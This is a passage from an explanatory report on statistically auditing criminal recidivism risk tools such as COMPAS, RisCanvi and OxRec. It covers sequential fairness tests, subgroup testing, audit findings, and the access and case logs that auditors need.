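If the audit allows a tolerance, the sceptic plays two games, one for each direction of the gap, and wins a round only to the extent that the gap exceeds the tolerance. The number of cases needed grows roughly with 1/(gap − tolerance)². At a tolerance of 5 points, a true gap of 6 points would take at least 25 times as many cases as a gap of 10. The games can only establish a violation, so if the sceptic never gets rich, the auditor has not shown that the tool is fair.

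Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, use a test that can also end in acceptance. After each case, the auditor finds the pair of group rates that best explains the results with a gap above the tolerance, and the best pair with a gap within it. The test statistic is

Λ = log( likelihood of the best pair above the tolerance / likelihood of the best pair within it )

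The audit finds a violation if Λ reaches 2.77, finds the tool compliant if Λ falls to −1.56, and otherwise continues. If the audit reaches 4,000 cases or runs out of data before either happens, the result is inconclusive.

Suppose the tolerance is 5 points and the tool has labelled 80 of 200 people in one group and 50 of 200 in the other as high risk. The rates are 40% and 25%, and Λ is about 2.3, so the audit continues. If the rates are still 40% and 25% after 300 people per group, Λ is about 3.5 and the auditor reports a violation.

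They tested three levels of access, in which the auditor sees only the tool's yes-or-no predictions, the predictions and the tool's probabilities, or the predictions and the log-odds from which the tool calculates those probabilities. The models predicted whether people in US census surveys had high incomes, and the groups were men and women. The table shows the average number of cases over 20 runs for the better-trained of two standard models.

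| Data and measure | True gap | Predictions only | Probabilities | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California: share predicted to have high incomes | 9.2 points | 2,349 | 2,157 | 708 |
| Adult: share predicted to have high incomes | 17.2 points | 191 | 94 | 77 |
| California: share of high earners identified | 2.0 points | 2,711 | 1,060 | 3,329 (often inconclusive) |
| Adult: share of high earners identified | 7.5 points | 2,751 (mostly inconclusive) | 2,757 (often inconclusive) | 2,512 (often inconclusive) |

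The most striking result is the fall from 2,349 cases to 708, but log-odds do not always reduce the number of cases an audit needs. In the third row, they increased it. In the last row, where the true gap was only 2.5 points above the tolerance, 80% of the audits that used predictions alone reached no verdict.

The tests that use probabilities or log-odds also measure a stand-in for the gap in predictions, the difference between the groups' average scores, which has its own tolerance. Suppose half of one group has a 30% risk and half has a 70% risk, while everyone in the other group has a 50% risk. Both groups average 50%, but with a cut-off of 60%, the tool labels half of the first group high risk and nobody in the second. An auditor with access to the scores should still report the gap in the tool's labels.

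Pitsiorlas and colleagues also compared their sequential test with one that always uses the full allowance of cases. In the last row, the fixed-size test was right every time and the sequential test only 20% of the time, counting inconclusive audits as wrong. This comparison is unfair to the sequential test because the fixed-size test used all 3,362 available cases and the "true" gap was calculated from those same cases, so the fixed-size test could not be wrong. Pitsiorlas and colleagues do not guarantee the sequential test's error rates, which is a more serious concern for a formal audit. In one setting with a true gap below 1 point, the sequential test found a violation in 2 of 20 runs.

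Sequential testing saves less time in recidivism audits than these figures suggest. Pennsylvania follows people for three years, so an auditor who starts with today's cases will wait three years for the first complete results. Sequential testing is more useful when the outcomes already exist but take a lot of work to look up, for example because someone has to match each person to court records in several counties.

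### Small groups and many comparisons

A tool may treat men and women alike and Black and white people alike, but still make more mistakes about young Black women. Checking such combinations quickly produces groups too small to test. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) calculate the minimum group size for comparing how often groups receive an unfavourable prediction. If 30% of the whole population receives one, a group of 10 shows a significant disadvantage only if at least 6 of its members do. If 90% of the population does, a group of fewer than 35 cannot show a significant disadvantage, even if every member receives an unfavourable prediction.

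For small groups, Ferrara and colleagues replace the usual formula with a Bayesian test. The test starts by treating all possible rates as equally plausible, uses the observed counts to update how plausible each rate is, and then draws many values of the gap from the result to form an interval. This interval is more trustworthy than the usual formula's, but a group of 12 people still provides little evidence.

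Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If an auditor tests 58 groups separately at the 5% level and the tool treats them all alike, about three will be flagged by chance. One remedy is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) uses to limit the expected share of flags that are false. The auditor ranks the groups by p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if the group had no excess gap. To limit that expected share to 10%, the auditor finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most 0.10·k/58, and flags the first k groups. If only one group is flagged, its p-value must be at most about 0.0017.

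Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, examined 58 groups defined by race, sex and age in COMPAS data on 6,781 people. They flagged groups whose false positive rate was more than 5 points above the average, while limiting the expected share of false flags to 10%. To certify that a group is treated acceptably, they require the limits on every group's gap to hold at once with 95% confidence. This standard is stricter because wrongly clearing a tool does more harm than wrongly flagging it. The auditor finds the limits by resampling the data many times and recording the largest error across all groups, after scaling for group size. The method allows groups to overlap, but the limits for small groups are often too wide to be useful.

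Tang and colleagues' simulations show how many violations an audit can miss when it takes these precautions. They divided 1,000 observations among 26 groups, half of which exceeded the tolerance by a wide margin. Certification found only 19% of the violating groups, and about 4% of its flags were false. The more sensitive screening test found 58%, and about 16% of its flags were false. When every group was exactly at the tolerance, screening flagged at least one group in 90% of simulated audits, compared with 5% for certification.

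*Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing* (2023) notes that the number of cases needed to test the largest gap grows with the number of groups. It proposes a less demanding measure, based on the average over the worst-served groups, which takes far fewer cases to test. However, that average can hide one small, badly served group. For a court, it may be better to name a few groups in advance, test those properly, and report results for the rest as exploratory.

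### Choosing which cases to examine

If examining each case takes a lot of time or money, the auditor may learn more by choosing cases carefully. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) presents a method in which the auditor repeatedly picks one person from each group and asks the tool's owner how the predictions for them differ. The auditor keeps a list of the patterns of differences that fit the answers so far, and asks only about sets of people for which those patterns imply different answers. The owner never reveals an individual prediction directly, which makes the model harder to copy.

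On models trained on COMPAS data, the method estimated the gap between groups with less error than an earlier active method. With a version designed for dishonest owners, the average error for a linear model rose only from 1.9 to 2.1 points when the owner could falsify up to 40% of answers.

However, the method measures only gaps in how often the tool makes each prediction. It uses no reoffending outcomes, so it can't show whether the predictions were right. An auditor can get a tool's prediction for any person at any time, but outcomes for released people come only from past records, and nobody can observe what a detained person would have done. The method also needs an owner who will answer the auditor's queries, and if the tool abstains, the owner would have to disclose the predictions it withheld.

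When outcomes come from past records, the auditor can still choose whose records to look up. If group B makes up a tenth of decided cases, a random sample of 2,000 will include about 200 of its members, and the margin of error for the accuracy gap will be about 5.8 percentage points. Looking up 1,000 people from each group instead reduces the margin to 3.5 points, if the archive contains that many from group B. Within each group, the auditor should select people at random or with known probabilities. Chugg and colleagues show how to correct a sequential test for unequal probabilities with inverse probability weighting, which again requires that every kind of person have some chance of being selected.

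## What have audits of deployed recidivism tools found, and with what access?

Audits of COMPAS in Florida, RisCanvi in Catalonia and OxRec in the Netherlands are detailed enough to compare. The auditors' access ranged from public records in Florida to source code in the Netherlands, and it largely determined which faults they could find. None of the three tools formally abstains, so a further question is how abstention would have changed each audit.

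### COMPAS in Florida

COMPAS gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10, using a formula that its developer, Northpointe, kept secret. In *Machine Bias*, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) at the news organization ProPublica audited the tool without access to the formula. They obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County in 2013 and 2014 and checked who faced new charges within two years, the developer's own benchmark.

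Of the people COMPAS predicted would reoffend, 61% were arrested again within two years, counting offences as minor as driving with an expired licence. Of those it predicted would commit a violent crime, only 20% did. The best-known results compare Black and white defendants, counting scores of 5 or more as "higher risk". Anyone can recalculate these results because ProPublica published its data.

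| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 64% of 3,696 | 67% of 2,454 |
| False positive rate | 45% (805 of 1,795) | 23% (349 of 1,488) |
| False negative rate | 28% (532 of 1,901) | 48% (461 of 966) |
| Reoffending among people labelled higher risk | 63% (1,369 of 2,174) | 59% (505 of 854) |

The tool was about equally accurate for both races, but Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to get a higher-risk label. Angwin and colleagues then compared defendants of the same age and gender with similar records of past crime and later reoffending. Black defendants were still 45% more likely to get a higher-risk label for any future crime, and 77% more likely to get one for future violent crime. Without the formula, the journalists could not say which inputs caused the difference.

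Northpointe disputed the analysis, and its researchers emphasized the last row of the table, which shows that people labeled higher risk reoffended at nearly the same rate in both races. Both sides had their figures right, but they relied on standards that conflict when groups reoffend at different rates. The last row matters most to a judge who wants to know what a label means, while the false positive rate matters more to a defendant who will not reoffend and could be jailed because of a wrong label.

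In 2019, Matias Barenstein showed that ProPublica had applied its two-year cut-off to people who did not reoffend but not to people who did. The dataset therefore contained over 40% more reoffenders than it should have, which raised the reoffending rate from about 36% to 45%. This barely affects the false positive rate, because that rate counts only people who did not reoffend. But it inflates the last row of the table, so the error affected the figures that Northpointe relied on more than it affected ProPublica's main finding.

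Most of the debate left out the 637 Hispanic defendants in the two-year data. Melissa Hamilton, a legal scholar, analysed them separately in 2019 and concluded that COMPAS overpredicted their reoffending. Because the group is small, her estimates are less precise than those for Black and white defendants. But comparing only those two groups, the largest in the data, would have missed the overprediction.

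If COMPAS had abstained on some defendants, the public records might have contained no scores for them. Suppose it had withheld predictions for 500 of the 1,795 Black defendants who did not reoffend, including 300 it would have labeled higher risk, and for 300 of the 1,488 white defendants who did not reoffend, including 150 it would have labeled higher risk. The false positive rates among the defendants it did score would have been 39% for Black defendants and 17% for white defendants. Without the withheld predictions, ProPublica could have determined only that the rates across all defendants were between 28% and 56% for Black defendants and between 13% and 34% for white defendants. Because those ranges overlap, ProPublica could not have shown that the underlying scores had a higher false positive rate for Black defendants.

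### RisCanvi in Catalonia

Catalan prisons have used RisCanvi since 2009 to help decide on parole, prison conditions and rehabilitation. It combines 43 facts about a prisoner into a low, medium or high risk level. Twenty of these facts are fixed, such as age at first offence, and the other 23, such as education, can change.

In 2024, the Catalan Department of Justice published an audit of the recidivism tool RisCanvi by the data company Dribia. Dribia recommended replacing the tool with CatBoost, a more complex kind of model that combines many decision trees. According to Singh and Castillo, external audits found that RisCanvi missed a large share of reoffenders and that its false positive rate differed significantly between Spanish nationals and foreigners.

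Singh and Castillo had much more data than ProPublica did. Through a long collaboration with the department's research centre, they obtained each prisoner's 43 inputs and the records needed to determine who had reoffended. Staff had been applying the department's five-year return-to-prison definition of reoffending by hand, which was slow. The new study used about 17 times as many releases as the current model was trained on.

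People can return to prison for an offence committed before their earlier prison term, because courts can take years to sentence them. The researchers therefore wrote a program that searches each person's cases, except the one that led to the current release, for crimes committed after the release date. In the published outline, a new period of preventive detention also counts, dated from the day it began. Specialists in the department checked random samples of the results and explained any mistakes, and the researchers revised the rules until the two sides agreed. The final version reproduced every official label for releases between 2010 and 2015. This shows that the program follows the department's definition, which may still miss some reoffending.

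They then tested several models on the 1,881 people released in 2019, of whom 29% reoffended.

| Releases in 2019 | RisCanvi | CatBoost | Lowest-risk policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71.5% | 63.6% | 71.2% |
| False positive rate | 5.2% | 46.6% | 27.8% |
| False negative rate | 84.3% | 12.1% | 31.1% |
| Largest gap between groups, false positive rate | 7.5 points | 11.4 points | 0.5 points |
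| Largest gap between groups, false negative rate | 15.0 points | 5.4 points | 5.9 points |

RisCanvi's accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because labelling everyone low risk would have been right 71% of the time. The tool missed about 460 of the roughly 545 people who reoffended. The lowest-risk policy, a new method explained below, was just as accurate and missed only about 170, but it wrongly flagged around 370 people, compared with RisCanvi's 70. RisCanvi's strict cut-off probably explains part of this difference, since lowering it would also catch more reoffenders and wrongly flag more people. The table does not show how much better the new models are at distinguishing people who reoffend from those who do not.

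For the deployed tool, Singh and Castillo report the largest gap between any two groups but not each group's error rates. The 7.5-point gap in false positive rates is large for a tool whose overall rate is 5.2%, but the table does not identify the groups. In their data, reoffending rates were 42% for foreigners and 37% for nationals, and 47% for women and 38% for men. Those differences alone could produce unequal error rates.

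The results for women are especially uncertain, because only 655 of the 17,542 releases were of women. If the 2019 releases had the same proportion, they included about 70 women, of whom perhaps 50 did not reoffend. One more wrong label among those 50 would raise the false positive rate for women by 2 points. The researchers also combine sex with age and nationality, so some groups are even smaller. The largest gap, 0.5 points, is therefore partly due to chance, and would probably be bigger in another year's releases.

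#### When equally good models disagree

Many formulas can predict reoffending about equally well, so a prisoner's label might depend on which one the developer chose. To measure this, Singh and Castillo built 78 simple points-based models with similar accuracy and similar gaps between groups. They applied Cooper and colleagues' self-consistency measure, which is the chance that two randomly chosen models agree about a person. If 27 of the 78 models were wrong about each person, that chance would be only 54%.

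The actual figure for the 2019 releases was 91%, and all 78 models agreed about nearly 70% of people, even though they gave quite different weights to the same facts. Most disagreements concerned people close to the cut-off. Cooper and colleagues found much less agreement among models trained on COMPAS data, but those models did not have to meet the same conditions as the Catalan ones, which had to have small gaps between groups and could not lower a person's score for an unfavourable fact. The 91% covers only the models this search found, so another acceptable model might still give a prisoner the opposite label.

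The lowest-risk policy gives each prisoner the lowest score that any of the 78 models produces, so it labels someone a likely reoffender only if all the models do. Singh and Castillo justify this with the legal principle that doubt should favour the accused, and acknowledge that it misses more reoffenders. The policy had the best average of accuracy on reoffenders and accuracy on non-reoffenders, ahead of combining the models' predictions or choosing a model at random.

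Choosing the lowest score may have done well partly because of how the researchers built the training data. For releases from 2015 to 2018, they included people who had already reoffended but left out everyone else, because the five-year follow-up was not complete before the test year. As a result, about 55% of the people in the training data were reoffenders, compared with 29% in the test year. ProPublica's data had a similar imbalance by mistake, but here it was deliberate and did not affect the test data. Models trained this way tend to overpredict reoffending, and choosing the lowest score partly corrects for that.

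The models disagreed about roughly 30% of people. An abstaining version of the tool could have sent these cases to prison staff without a label, while the lowest-risk policy labels them all low risk. Which is better depends on whether staff can tell who among these people will reoffend. Singh and Castillo cite research in which both experts and the public overestimated the risk, which suggests that sending the cases to staff would leave some prisoners worse off than labeling them low risk. To find out, the department would have to record what staff decided in those cases.

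RisCanvi was still in use when the study appeared. The study covers each prisoner's last assessment, usually made six to nine months before release, so it does not measure how accurate the tool was when it influenced earlier decisions about parole or prison conditions.

### OxRec in the Netherlands

From 2018 until February 2026, the three Dutch probation organizations used OxRec, a tool developed at the University of Oxford, to help them advise prosecutors and judges about suspects and offenders. Probation workers entered 13 facts about a person, such as age, income and drug use, and the tool estimated the risk of any new offence and of a violent one. For any new offence, a risk below 30% was "low", 30–50% was "medium" and anything higher was "high". Workers used OxRec more than 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024.

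The Inspectorate of Justice and Security, a government watchdog, investigated between January and October 2025 and published *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms") in February 2026. Its inspectors read the source code, version history and training material, and interviewed staff. They found three faults in the software, all present since 2018.

The most serious fault was that the programmers had swapped the formulas for prisoners and for everyone else. The tool therefore underestimated prisoners' risk and overestimated the risk of people who were not in prison. The programmers had also used the wrong number for drug problems, 0.512 instead of 0.571, so the tool slightly underestimated the risk of any new offence for people who had them. The third fault was that the software treated people who had spent less than six months in prison as if they had not been there. Because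 the formulas were swapped, these people got the correct formula by accident, and correcting only the swap would have given them the wrong one.

#### How many people were affected

The inspectors calculated OxRec's results for all 2.9 million possible combinations of inputs, first as the developer intended and then as the probation organizations had implemented it.

| Risk category compared with the intended one | Any new offence | Violent offence |
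|---|---|---|
| Same | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

The widely reported figure that 21% of cases were in the wrong category comes from the first column. The inspectorate's press release, *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026), gives a higher figure of about a quarter. Both figures are shares of possible combinations, not of real people. Each combination counts once, whether it describes thousands of people or nobody. Half of the combinations describe women, for instance, although far fewer than half of offenders are women.

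This also casts doubt on the finding that most errors made the risk look too low. Three of OxRec's four options for time in prison are six months or longer. If the simulation gave each option equal weight, about three quarters of its combinations described longer-term prisoners, whose risk the swap lowered. That may be why the estimate for any new offence was too low in 75% of combinations. Probation organizations also advise on many people who are not in prison, so overestimates could have been more common in practice. The organizations could find out by running the corrected formula on their past cases.

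The inspectors did not compare the tool's predictions with actual reoffending, so "incorrect" here means a category the developer did not intend. The intended version also had weaknesses. The developer had trained it on 37,100 people held in Swedish prisons between 2001 and 2009. In a test on 15,401 Dutch people, a reoffender had a 68% chance of scoring higher than a non-reoffender, compared with 75% in Sweden. The tool also overestimated Dutch reoffending, so the developer lowered everyone's estimated risk by the same factor without retraining the model. The Dutch version defined 11 of the 13 inputs differently from the Swedish one. For example, it counted volunteering and looking after children as having a job, while the Swedish version counted only paid work.

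The Dutch version also dropped two of the original inputs. The developer had no Dutch data on severe mental illness, so the tool treated everyone as not having one. It therefore underestimated the risk of people with psychosis, and workers had no way to enter the condition. The probation organizations removed migration background to avoid direct discrimination, but the tool then gave everyone 30.75% of the extra risk it had assigned to migrants, because that was the share of migrants among the Swedish prisoners.

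#### Inputs that may discriminate

Two of the remaining inputs, income and a score for the person's neighbourhood, may still indicate ethnic origin. The legal scholar Gijs van Dijck raised this concern about neighbourhoods in 2020. Dekker (2020), then the responsible minister, replied that the score selected people by socio-economic status and not by ethnicity. The inspectors point out that neither he nor the probation organizations explained why it could not select by both. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights regards both inputs as likely stand-ins for race or nationality and permits them only under strict conditions, such as evidence that they substantially improve predictions.

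The probation organizations had defended the neighbourhood score by saying that it changed the result by only 0–2% on average. If so, the score probably did limited harm, but it is also hard to argue that OxRec needed it. No one had tested how well OxRec worked without the two inputs, and the inspectors concluded that using them without such evidence was prohibited. *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* contains no error rates by ethnic origin, so it does not establish whether the tool was less accurate for people with a migration background.

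#### The government's response

The probation organizations learned of the first findings in July 2025, corrected the swapped formulas that autumn and stopped using OxRec on February 12, 2026, the day the findings became public. The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid (2026) told parliament in *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* that staff would assess risk without the tool for now, with a colleague checking their work. The organizations intend to bring OxRec back after verifying all the software and investigating possible discrimination.

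The letter also says that no one can work out whether the faults changed the advice in past cases, because workers' judgements cannot be reconstructed. In a later exchange, *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21) aan de Staatssecretaris* (Coenradie and Van Bruggen, 2026), a member of parliament asked whether anyone was known to have been demonstrably punished too harshly because of the tool. The state secretary answered no and referred to the letter. Since the letter says the effect on advice can't be established, his answer is not evidence that nobody was harmed. He also said that the organizations would remove inputs only if they led to unjustified distinctions, and agreed that ignoring factors linked to reoffending could make the estimates less realistic. The government promised parliament an update in autumn 2026.

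If OxRec had abstained for everyone in its medium category, the faults would have left the wrong cases to be decided without the tool. A prisoner whose intended risk of 33% was shown as 28% would have been labelled low risk instead of deferred. One whose intended risk of 52% was shown as 47% would have been deferred instead of labelled high risk. It might have done more good to abstain when information was missing, for example for people with severe mental illness, whose risk the tool was bound to underestimate.

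Suspending the tool is like having it abstain in every case. The probation organizations could use the suspension as a silent trial by logging corrected scores without showing them to staff.

### Which faults outcomes could have revealed

An auditor with OxRec's scores and reoffending records, but no access to the code, might have noticed the effects of the swapped formulas. This would have required checking prisoners separately from everyone else. Suppose the tool predicted that 350 of 1,000 prisoners would reoffend and 400 did, while it predicted that 410 of 1,000 other people would and 350 did. Overall, the tool would look well calibrated, with 760 predicted reoffenders and 750 actual ones. Even after separating the groups, the auditor might have blamed the old Swedish data and recommended retraining the model, without discovering the programming mistake.

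The error in the drug weighting would have been much harder to detect from outcomes. It lowers a 40% risk to about 38%, so an auditor would need around 6,000 drug users at that risk level to have an 80% chance of noticing it. The mistake about short prison terms would have been impossible to find this way, because the swap cancelled it out. Both errors are easy to find by comparing the code with the published formula.

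Reading the code has limits too. COMPAS could have had flawless software and still produced the error rates that ProPublica found, and an auditor could not tell from RisCanvi's formula that the tool misses 84% of reoffenders. Neither reading the code nor measuring error rates easily detects wrong inputs. Singh and Castillo cite reporting on another tool, where record-keeping errors contributed to parole denials for people who had made substantial progress. Finding such errors requires comparing the entries with the person's file.

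| | COMPAS | RisCanvi | OxRec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor | Angwin and colleagues | Singh and Castillo | Dutch inspectorate |
| Main evidence | Scores and later charges | Inputs, predictions and prison records | Source code, documents and interviews |
| Compared predictions with outcomes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Compared error rates between groups | Yes, by race | Largest gaps only | No |
| Checked the software for mistakes | No | No | Yes |
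| Measured how often staff departed from the tool | No | No | Yes |

### Whether staff followed the tool

Only the Dutch audit measured how often staff departed from the tool's result. Probation workers' final judgements matched OxRec's result in 78% of cases in 2023 and 2024, which implies more than 9,000 departures a year. The inspectors did not break this figure down by group or check whether the workers who disagreed were right. An auditor who linked these judgements to reoffending records could do both, and see whether human judgement reduced the tool's errors equally across groups.

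The 78% does not show that workers had independently reached the same conclusion, because the software displayed OxRec's result just before asking for the worker's own judgement. A training podcast told workers that their judgement alone was as reliable as tossing a coin, and suggested adjusting it if the tool's score was within a point or two of the category they had in mind. Some of the five workers the inspectors interviewed said the tool could decide doubtful cases, while others felt free to disagree with it. Recording each worker's judgement before showing the score would give an auditor much better evidence.

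Singh and Castillo cite reports of cases in Catalonia where prison staff lowered a high RisCanvi score and explained why, but prosecutors then used the original score to oppose parole. A court that stores withheld predictions for an auditor would also need to keep them out of the case file. Otherwise, prosecutors could still use a prediction against someone even though it was withheld because it was too uncertain.

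## What access does each test need, and how can an auditor get it?

COMPAS's error rates were calculated from public records, and OxRec's programming mistakes were found in its code. The access an auditor needs therefore depends on the test. The auditor should ask for it before a court starts using the tool, because information the software never saved can't be recovered later.

### Seven kinds of access

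The table lists the kinds of access roughly in order of how much they burden the tool's owner, from least to most. An auditor may have one kind without having those listed above it.

| Access | What the auditor can establish | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Published totals for each group | Coverage, and accuracy and error rates on decided cases, if the agency counted correctly | Results for smaller groups; accuracy of the withheld predictions, except within wide limits |
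| Case records with group, prediction, abstention flag, judge's decision and outcome | The same figures, checked independently; whole-system accuracy, as a range if judges detained people | What the tool would have predicted in deferred cases |
| Deferral scores and thresholds | Whether the tool followed its own rule; the effect of deferral at the threshold | The effect of deferral further from the threshold |
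| Withheld predictions | Full-coverage accuracy and the average effect of deferral for each group | How detained people would have behaved; why the tool makes its mistakes |
| Right to query the tool | Which facts change a prediction or trigger a deferral | Whether the predictions are right, or are what the developer intended |
| Code, training data and version history | Programming mistakes, badly defined inputs and past changes to thresholds | Error rates in use; how judges respond to the tool |
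| Power to have some cases answered at random | Accuracy on deferred cases without the full log; how seeing a prediction changes judges' decisions | How detained people would have behaved |

Published totals can be enough to support a legal case. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) describes how the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights examined a fraud-detection tool for childcare benefits using only counts of its past decisions for different groups. The results later served as evidence of indirect discrimination. But an outsider who has only totals cannot regroup the cases or check how the agency counted them.

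Case records solve those problems if there are enough of them. Zaccour and colleagues simulated audits with data on about 25,800 people released on parole in the US state of Georgia between 2013 and 2015. A model predicted who would reoffend within three years, and the simulated auditor compared the shares of Black and white people the model labelled likely reoffenders. When the true gap was 7 points, more than 10% of estimates from 1,000 records, and 25% of those from 500, got the direction of the gap wrong. Sampling error alone should reverse the gap in only about 1% and 5% of estimates. The simulation probably exaggerates the problem because it also resampled the data and retrained the model for each repetition.

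An auditor who has records but no predictions can try to rebuild the tool. In the recidivism simulation, rebuilding it took about 160% more records to give similarly reliable results, and the auditor had to know the developer's model type and settings. If the tool abstains on some cases, the auditor would also have to guess the deferral rule.

If the formula is public, an auditor with the inputs can calculate the withheld predictions without the vendor's help, because a points table gives a person the same score whether or not the tool shows it. These are the predictions the tool should have made. To check whether it made them, the auditor can repeat the calculation for cases the tool decided and compare the results with the predictions on file. This comparison would reveal a mistake like OxRec's swapped formulas.

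If the formula is secret, an auditor with limited bargaining power should ask for the withheld predictions first. They are the only item in the table that lets the auditor measure both full-coverage accuracy and the effect of deferral without changing how the court handles any case. They also reveal less about the tool than its code would.

### The minimum log

To run the main tests, an auditor needs the following for every case, whether or not the tool gave a prediction.

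| Field | What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Person and case | Codes in place of names, with one code per person across all cases | Several cases from one person are not independent evidence |
| Time and place | Date of the assessment, and the court | Practices differ between courts and change over time |
| Group | Race, ethnicity, sex and age, and who supplied each entry | Comparisons between groups |
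| Inputs | Every fact that staff entered, with blanks marked as blanks | Recalculating predictions and finding wrong entries |
| Version | Software version, cut-offs and deferral thresholds in force that day | Results from different versions may not be comparable |
| Prediction | The probability and the label, including withheld ones | Full-coverage accuracy and calibration |
| Deferral score | The number the tool compared with its threshold | Checking the rule and comparing cases near the threshold |
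| Status | Decided, deferred or ineligible for a score, with the reason | Separating abstentions from exclusions and missing files |
| What the judge saw | The label, the probability, a warning or nothing, and when | Separating true deferrals from overrides |
| Judge | A code for each judge, and how the court assigned the case | Comparing lenient and strict judges |
| Decision | Release, detention, bail amount or sentence, any conditions, and the judge's reasons for rejecting a prediction | Whole-system accuracy |
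| Custody | Dates on which the person entered and left jail or prison | Some people stay in jail after a judge grants release |
| Outcome | Date and type of each new arrest, charge, conviction and prison sentence, and the date the follow-up ended | Testing whether results depend on the definition of reoffending |

The field most likely to be missing is the record of what the judge saw. In the worked example, judges were right in 300 of group B's 500 deferred cases. Suppose a risk level still appeared on the judge's screen in 200 of those cases, and judges were right in 140 of them. They would have been right in 160 of the 300 cases where they saw no risk level, or 53%. An auditor without this field would report 60% as the accuracy of unaided judges. An auditor with it could separate the two sets of cases, though the sets might also differ in difficulty.

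The judge's code is just as important, and courts may be more reluctant to share it. Without it, an auditor cannot compare lenient and strict judges to narrow the range of results left possible by missing outcomes. The code allows this comparison without naming the judges, although it does little to hide their identities in a court with only two. If several judges handle a case, the log should show who made each decision.

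If staff later correct a person's record, the log should also keep the old value, because the tool used it to make its prediction.

### Why querying the tool is not enough

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that audits should not rely only on feeding cases to a system and looking at its answers. They recommend that auditors also get "white-box" access to the model's inner workings and "outside-the-box" access to the code, documentation, training data, internal test results and details of how people use the system.

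Their first reason is that a complex system can receive so many different inputs that an auditor has to guess which ones to test. This problem matters less for a recidivism tool with about a dozen inputs, because an auditor can test every combination, as the Dutch inspectors did with OxRec.

Their second reason is that someone who can only submit queries cannot test the parts of a system separately. This is more serious than the first reason for a tool that abstains, because when the tool returns "no prediction", the auditor can't tell whether the model was unsure or a separate rule blocked the answer. To find out, the auditor would need the deferral code or a version of the tool with abstention switched off.

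Casper and colleagues also warn that a developer who knows the test cases can change the system's predictions for them without fixing the underlying flaw. An auditor can make this harder by mixing real cases from the court's log with new ones and checking that the test copy gives the real cases the same predictions the court received. Even unaltered predictions give little indication of what caused a problem or how to correct it. OxRec's swapped formulas, for instance, would have been hard to recognize from queries alone.

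Much of the case for white-box access concerns neural networks, whose internal calculations are hard to interpret. In a points table, the weights are the whole model, so an auditor who has them needs no special methods to interpret it. The outside-the-box material is likely to be more useful because it can show, for example, that the developer trained the tool on prisoners from another country or changed a threshold shortly before the period under audit.

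*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit requires at least the ability to query the system. Querying provides concrete evidence about the particular system, works for any type of model and carries fewer risks than deeper access. This minimum may not be sufficient, however, and querying suits recidivism tools less well than chatbots. An auditor can judge many of a chatbot's answers by reading them, but can check a prediction of reoffending only against what the person later did.

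### Secrecy, privacy and cost

Tool owners have reasons to limit access, some of them good. A competitor could copy a points table from a single page. Case records contain criminal histories, and a person's age, court, offence and arrest date may identify them even without a name. Access to the live system creates another route for hackers. Hosting auditors and answering their questions also takes staff time.

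Other refusals are harder to justify. Zaccour and colleagues report that the Dutch government refused to allow a technical audit of SyRI, its welfare-fraud system, and that the British government dropped a biased visa algorithm in 2020 without sharing further information about it. In another case they describe, a tool's owner cited privacy and refused to give journalists the true outcomes, so the journalists could compare how often the tool flagged each group but not how often it was right. Defendants cannot change their age or past convictions, which weakens some owners' argument that people would game a tool if they knew how it worked.

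Casper and colleagues propose several safeguards. The owner can keep the model and data on its own computers and let the auditor run calculations there. The auditor can write those calculations using mock data, then submit them to run on the real system. For deeper access, auditors can work in a secure room at the owner's premises, as nuclear inspectors do. Contracts can impose confidentiality and bar conflicts of interest, as they do in financial auditing. Casper and colleagues also suggest that someone should settle disputes when a developer objects to a request.

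In a lawsuit, a judge can order disclosure to the other side's experts and forbid them to share the material, but such an order may also keep the findings secret. An auditor negotiating a contract should insist on the right to publish the methods and the results for each group, even if the formula stays confidential. A zero-knowledge proof lets an auditor check the model without seeing it, but only on questions that both sides agreed on beforehand.

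Privacy measures can make an audit less accurate. The one that worked best in the simulations was differential privacy, which adds random noise to each published count to make it hard to tell whether a particular person is in the data. The noise changes each count by an average of 1/ε people, where ε is a number called the privacy budget. Zaccour and colleagues found that ε = 0.05 was usually good enough with more than 5,000 records, but that 1,000 records needed about 0.5.

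Abstention requires more caution because it splits the data into smaller cells. In group A of the worked example, judges made 60 right and 40 wrong decisions in deferred cases. With ε = 0.5, noise changes each count by 2 people on average, which has little effect on the measured accuracy. With ε = 0.05, the average change is 20. The published counts might then be 40 right and 50 wrong, making the judges' accuracy appear to be 44% instead of 60%.

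Removing fields can distort an audit's results. When the simulated auditor had to query the recidivism model with incomplete records, the results became unreliable once five to seven of its less important inputs were missing. Where the real gap between groups was large, missing inputs made it look smaller. Missing values in one group's records also distorted the results. In the high-disparity version of the recidivism data, which the researchers created by reassigning people's race, deleting 5% of the disadvantaged group's values in the five most important fields pushed more than 99% of estimates outside the range of the full audit. The owner can avoid this problem by saving the tool's predictions before removing fields, because the auditor then doesn't have to run the tool again.

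Synthetic data, which a program generates to resemble real records, did worst. Zaccour and colleagues tried four generators, and the data from all four made real gaps between groups look smaller. Data from one always made the groups look equal. Synthetic records that a vendor offers in place of a case log therefore cannot support a finding of equal treatment.

### Race and other protected data

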